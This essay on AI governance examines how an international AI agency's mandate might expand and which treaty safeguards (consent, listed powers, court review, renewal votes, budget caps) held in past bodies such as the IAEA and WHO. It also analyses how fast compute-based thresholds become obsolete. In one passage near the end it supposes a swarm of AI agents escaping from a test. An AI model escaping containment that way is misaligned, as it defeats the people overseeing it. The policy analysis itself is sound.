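*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted July 2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would start with far weaker powers and gain more over time. The agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share AI's benefits. National AI safety institutes would first test models and compare results, and governments would then agree on common standards at summits. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Remote checks on chips would follow, and eventually inspectors would visit data centres.

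Belfield presents this growth as an advantage. He writes that the agency's safeguards and responsibilities "could evolve incrementally over time", as the IAEA's did, and he expects the early structures themselves to create pressure to close loopholes and prevent free-riding. The case for this approach is strong, because governments can learn from each stage before they accept the next and don't have to design a complete inspection system before knowing what it should look for. But a critic of mandate expansion would describe the process similarly, as one in which a body's first tasks create demand for more.

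This is less worrying if states can refuse the next stage, as they could with the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Belfield would back his agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that failed to meet the agency's standards. If a country joined when monitoring meant checking published documents, and the agency later added inspections, the country could legally refuse them. But it might then be unable to buy the next generation of chips, and Belfield notes that old chips quickly become uncompetitive.

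He acknowledges that on-site inspections are politically contentious, and would confine them to the largest clusters and design them to protect trade secrets. He also accepts that critics may see the chip agreement as arrogant overreach that divides countries into those allowed a technology and those denied it, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He replies that American export controls already restrict chip sales around the world, and that his plan would at least give excluded countries a way to qualify. This is a fair reply to countries that cannot buy the chips now, but it is less persuasive for countries that already can.

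Belfield and the MIRI team both want rules that tighten as AI improves. Lowering a threshold to offset better algorithms roughly preserves the original bargain, but restricting a new field of research or adding inspections changes what states agreed to. The MIRI draft lets the Director-General change thresholds and research limits by the same emergency procedure, so a government that wants adjustable thresholds must also let the Director-General change the research limits.

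## Which safeguards worked, and what an AI body could adopt

In most of the disputes below, the organization kept its new role. Where a safeguard made a difference, it usually changed which states the new role bound or who paid for it.

| Case | What grew | Who wanted it | Safeguard in place | What the safeguard did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, bioethics | A new field of work | The director-general | States' consent to any binding treaty | Stopped a cloning convention but not the non-binding declarations |
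| WHO, nuclear weapons | A proposed role in legal questions about weapons | A majority of members | Listed functions, applied by a court | Stopped the expansion |
| ILO, right to strike | The reading of a 1948 treaty | An expert committee, with most governments accepting | Advisory opinion | Confirmed the reading |
| ICAO Council | Rulings on aviation disputes within wider conflicts | States bringing complaints | Binding appeal to a court | Upheld the Council in both decided disputes; two appeals are pending |
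| IMF, loan conditions | The range of policies a loan covers | Large shareholders, donors, staff and some borrowers | Guidelines that the Executive Board wrote and applies | Moved conditions towards core subjects without reducing their number |
| WHO, health emergencies | Public warnings and emergency declarations | The secretariat, then most members | Expiry dates and a right to opt out | Expiry did little; the opt-out protected states that used it |
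| IAEA, Additional Protocol | Access beyond declared sites | The secretariat and most members | Separate ratification | Left states that declined unbound |
| IAEA, state-level concept | The planning of inspections | The secretariat | Oversight by the Board | Produced written assurances; the concept continued |
| OPCW, Syria | Naming those behind chemical attacks | Britain and a large majority | Two-thirds vote | Did not block it; another country would need a new vote |
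| FATF | The crimes and threats covered | Member governments | End date on the mandate | Removed no major task before ministers dropped it |
| UN peacekeeping | Forces the Charter does not mention | A majority of members | Court review, then refusal to pay | The Court upheld the costs; the refusing states still avoided paying |
| EU AI Act | Commission powers over technical rules | The EU legislature | Closed list, objections to single acts, tacit renewal | Untested, since the Commission does not appear to have used the powers |
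| UN AI Panel | A yearly review of AI research | Most of the General Assembly | Narrow written task | Has held so far, without satisfying the United States |

### Where each safeguard held

Fresh consent has the best record, both for the IAEA's Additional Protocol and for the WHO's 2024 amendments. It protects each state, even one with few allies. But it leaves coverage patchy, which matters most when the states that decline are the ones other states worry about. Consent also means less when a government can't easily refuse, such as when it needs an IMF loan.

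Lists of powers constrained organizations when outsiders applied them, as judges did with the WHO's listed functions. Limits were weaker where the organization applied them itself, as the IMF's Executive Board does with its guidelines and the WHO's director-general does when renewing recommendations.

Review by an outside judge may not restrain an organization. International judges sided with the organization over peacekeeping costs, the right to strike and the jurisdiction of the ICAO Council, and each ruling strengthened the legal basis for the disputed power. An outvoted state can expect to win only if the new task clearly belongs to another field, as disarmament did in the WHO's case. Most states also cannot bring such a case alone.

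Time limits worked only for governments that wanted a mandate to end and could block its renewal, as Russia did with the joint OPCW–UN investigation in Syria. The Financial Action Task Force had no such opponent. A state without a veto can seek concessions at renewal only if its vote might change the result.

Any group of members with enough votes to block the budget can protect itself. The largest members, which pay the most, can also withhold money or stay away, so they need written safeguards least. This is awkward for an AI treaty, because the governments with the most influence over the drafting will have the least need for a court or an opt-out.

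### Whether the cases are typical

The comparison is skewed because these disputes are all well known. If an agency's staff drop an idea because the treaty plainly excludes it, the safeguard has worked, but there is no vote or court case to study. Listed powers and strict amendment rules are therefore probably stronger than these cases suggest. The comparison also leaves out growth that nobody contested, and including it might make the safeguards look weaker. A set of disputes also cannot show how often organizations expand.

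The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks, with colleagues, have tried to measure this with a much larger sample. In *Measuring International Authority* (2017), they scored 76 organizations for every year from 1950, or their founding if later, to 2010. The sample runs from the UN and the World Bank to regional bodies such as the Andean Community (Marks, Hooghe and colleagues, *Measurement of International Authority (MIA)*). The scores cover "delegation", meaning authority that states hand to bodies they do not directly control, such as secretariats and courts, and "pooling", meaning authority they exercise jointly, for instance by majority vote.

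*Discovering cooperation* (Lenz, Ceka and colleagues, 2022) extended the delegation scores to 2019 for 41 regional organizations and found that growth in delegation was normal. Among the 20 organizations that could be tracked from 1975 to 2019, the average score rose from 0.14 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is roughly what an organization would gain by creating a secretariat with the sole right to propose policy and a shared right to make proposals in two other areas. In 1,888 year-to-year observations, delegation fell only 22 times.

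But authority did not change in six of the 41 organizations, and it changed by less than 0.02 in another four. Two lost authority overall, the Economic Community of Central African States and CERN, the European physics laboratory. The general rise also slowed in the 2010s.

Lenz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to whether the founding treaty sets a fixed goal, such as free trade in specified sectors, or commits members to an open-ended one, such as an "ever closer union". The North American Free Trade Agreement had a fixed goal, and its members reformed its institutions once in about thirty years, with little effect. Mercosur, the South American bloc, had an open-ended goal, and its members reformed its institutions eight times, delegating more to them each time.

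In the proposed mechanism, a vague purpose first lets members take up new subjects without renegotiating the treaty. The added subjects make decisions more complicated, so members then give staff and courts more authority to set agendas, supply information and settle disputes. Lenz and colleagues measured the spread into new subjects by counting how many of 25 policy areas each organization worked in, using evidence such as budgets, protocols and new committees. They conclude that open-ended treaties enable this growth, and argue that public controversy slows it where most members are democracies. *Institutional pioneers in world politics*, a 2016 study of regional bodies, found that contact with the European Union was associated with more delegation in organizations with open-ended treaties, but not in those whose purpose was clear from the start.

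Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in the *Online appendix to “A Theory of International Organization”*, make a different but compatible argument, that organizations take on new policy areas more readily when their members feel part of a community. They say they settled on their approach after "plenty of detours and dead ends", so its fit with the data is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. If they are right, an AI body that includes rivals such as the United States and China should be less prone to expand into new policy areas than a regional union.

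The evidence favors giving a new body a fixed goal, but it has limits. Governments that sign an open-ended treaty may already want the organization to grow, and if so, copying the wording of a narrow treaty would not reproduce its results. The delegation scores are also based on formal rules, so they would not reflect the WHO's travel warnings in 2003 or most of the growth in IMF conditions. And a fixed goal did not stop the IAEA from gaining stronger powers over the same subject.

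### How long a compute threshold lasts

An AI body's main rule may be a number that better algorithms and data steadily make obsolete. The older organizations' rules did not become obsolete as quickly.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. They used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and three families of Llama models to work out how much capability increases with computation. They attributed the remaining improvement in leading models to better methods.

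At that rate, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today will need about 1.7 × 10^23 in a year and 2.8 × 10^22 in two. After two years, a body that could not lower its threshold from 10^24 would permit training runs 36 times larger than a developer needed for that capability. Even with inspectors and a budget, the body could no longer control it.

Suppose instead that the treaty lets the body lower the threshold by at most a factor of ten. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the computation needed after t years is 10^24 divided by r^t. The body reaches the limit of its power when r^t = 10, at t = 1 / log₁₀(r). For a sixfold yearly gain, this is 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

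The sixfold figure is uncertain, and newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, largely because one of the three Llama families gives much faster results than the others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an older estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the requirement halved every 8.4 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study.

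Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Unlike most earlier estimates, this guess includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measured how fast later developers match a capability that others have already reached. Its author got 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged the data, and ultimately expects about 20-fold.

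| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | How long a tenfold cut lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold (halving every 8.4 months) | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 28 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 15 months |
| Tenfold | 10^23 | 10^22 | 12 months |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

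The fastest rates probably apply least to a treaty like the MIRI draft. Developers catch up quickly partly because they can train a small model on the output of a stronger one, and if the treaty works, nobody will have built the stronger one. Epoch AI also describes experiments in which newer methods helped more as training runs grew. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A cap on the size of training runs might therefore slow the measured gains.

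However, AI may be speeding up the research. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If efficiency also improved twice as fast, every figure in the last column would halve.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. He warned that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports. Anthropic has favoured a threshold of 10^25 since June. The company also wants the threshold reviewed at least once a year and eventually based on capability instead of computation, according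 to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Lowering the limit on computation also means more enforcement work. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous training could move to small clusters that nobody monitors, and that limits on computation would probably stop working if a single consumer chip were enough for such training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that hardware performance at a given price grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, this would make a given capability nearly eight times cheaper to reach each year. A body that only keeps pace with the technology will therefore inspect more places every year, and small laboratories will see this as mandate expansion.

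### Numbers within a range, subjects by amendment

The most valuable clause would let the body move a threshold within a range that every party had ratified, but require an amendment to add a new subject, such as research or robotics. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the Commission update its threshold but not add a new area of high-risk use.

The range of permitted thresholds has to be wide enough to last at least until the treaty can be amended. The IAEA needed about three years and four months to get from the start of Programme 93+2 to an approved protocol, before any state ratified it. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the computation required would fall by a factor of about 400 in that time, so a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would need a floor near 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The cluster of 16 chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could do that much computation in under two days. A range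 wide enough to be useful therefore formally extends to small laboratories from the first day, which is its main drawback. Drafters could reduce this problem by limiting each year's cut in the threshold to a factor of ten and requiring a members' vote for the lowest part of the range.

Changing the unit in which a limit is measured is harder than changing the number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A treaty could list two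 or three permitted measures and let members vote to switch between them, though a switch may make the limit apply to developers who were well outside the old one.

### The other clauses and what they cost

**Listed powers and exclusions.** A treaty that lists the body's powers should also list what the body may never do, and state that no power follows merely from the treaty's purpose. That rule would counter the reasoning in *Reparation for Injuries*, which courts would otherwise probably apply. However, governments could use the exclusions to hide prohibited work. If the treaty excludes military AI, as the terms of the UN Panel do, a government could put a prohibited training run in a military laboratory.

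An AI body's emergency orders could lapse after thirty days unless its members voted to keep them, and the body could be barred from issuing an order with substantially the same effect for a year without such a vote. The MIRI draft has the thirty-day limit but not the ban on repetition. With the ban, a deadlock among the members could end a justified order after thirty days, and a developer who expected the deadlock would only have to wait for the order to lapse. Someone would also have to judge whether a slightly different order had substantially the same effect.

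**Renewal by positive vote.** Each major power, such as challenge inspections, would end after five years unless members voted to renew it. Renewing powers separately avoids the all-or-nothing choice the Task Force's members faced. Requiring a two-thirds vote would prevent a single state from blocking renewal to extract concessions, but it would also give a state that objected alone little protection. If members fail to renew the power to adjust a threshold, the existing threshold should stay in force, though it would soon be out of date.

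An AI body's treaty could let any party ask a standing panel of judges, with technical advisers, whether a decision was within the body's powers. The panel would have to rule within sixty days, and its ruling would bind the body. The treaty should also require the body to point to a listed power, because judges may otherwise presume that its acts are valid, as the International Court of Justice did for the United Nations in 1962.

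Rulings need to be fast because the computation needed for a given capability falls quickly. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it falls by about a quarter in sixty days, and would fall by more than 99 percent in the three years that the WHO's request took. New thresholds could reasonably stay in force during a case, while disputed inspections wait until it is decided. A determined government could still object to everything, and large states may not join a treaty whose judges can overrule them.

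**A capped budget** would limit how many staff the body could hire to look for new work. The cap would have to cover voluntary contributions too, or donors could pay for whatever the members had refused to fund. But if the cap were fixed, the body could inspect a smaller share of sites as the rules came to cover smaller clusters. Tying the cap to the number of monitored sites would fix this, but it would also give staff a financial reason to favour lower thresholds. The cap is probably the weakest of these clauses, because an emergency order costs almost nothing to issue.

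**Withdrawal.** A right to withdraw reassures a government that worries it cannot predict how the body will change, and a year's notice gives the other parties time to respond. But the MIRI draft shows that this right may be of little use to a country that depends on imported chips. Allowing a party to reject one new power while remaining bound by its other obligations would serve small states better, though it would not work for a limit that every developer must observe.

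### The objection from new dangers

Tight limits could leave the body unable to act on a danger its founders did not list. AI could easily expose such a gap, as SARS did in the WHO's 1969 rules. For example, a treaty that regulates only large training runs would not cover a swarm of agents that escapes from a test. IT之家 reports that McCandlish has made this point about existing law, noting that sole reliance on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

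A body can respond quickly to a new danger without the power to issue binding orders about it. On a subject outside its list, it could immediately publish warnings, ask governments for information and call an emergency meeting, but only its members could make its advice binding. Governments could also act under their own laws in the meantime, as many did during COVID-19. The WHO's response to SARS, which relied on non-binding warnings, supports this division.

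Limits may also attract members. Most states with IAEA safeguards agreements accepted the Additional Protocol, although they were free to decline it. But the United States did not support the UN Panel despite its narrow terms, so limits will not always bring in the states that drafters need most.

The reply is weakest when a danger develops faster than governments can negotiate and warnings are not enough. If a dangerous system could spread within days and one leading government refused to restrain its own developers, the body's advice would not stop the spread. A government's willingness to accept broad emergency powers will therefore depend on how likely it thinks such an event is, which legal drafting cannot settle.
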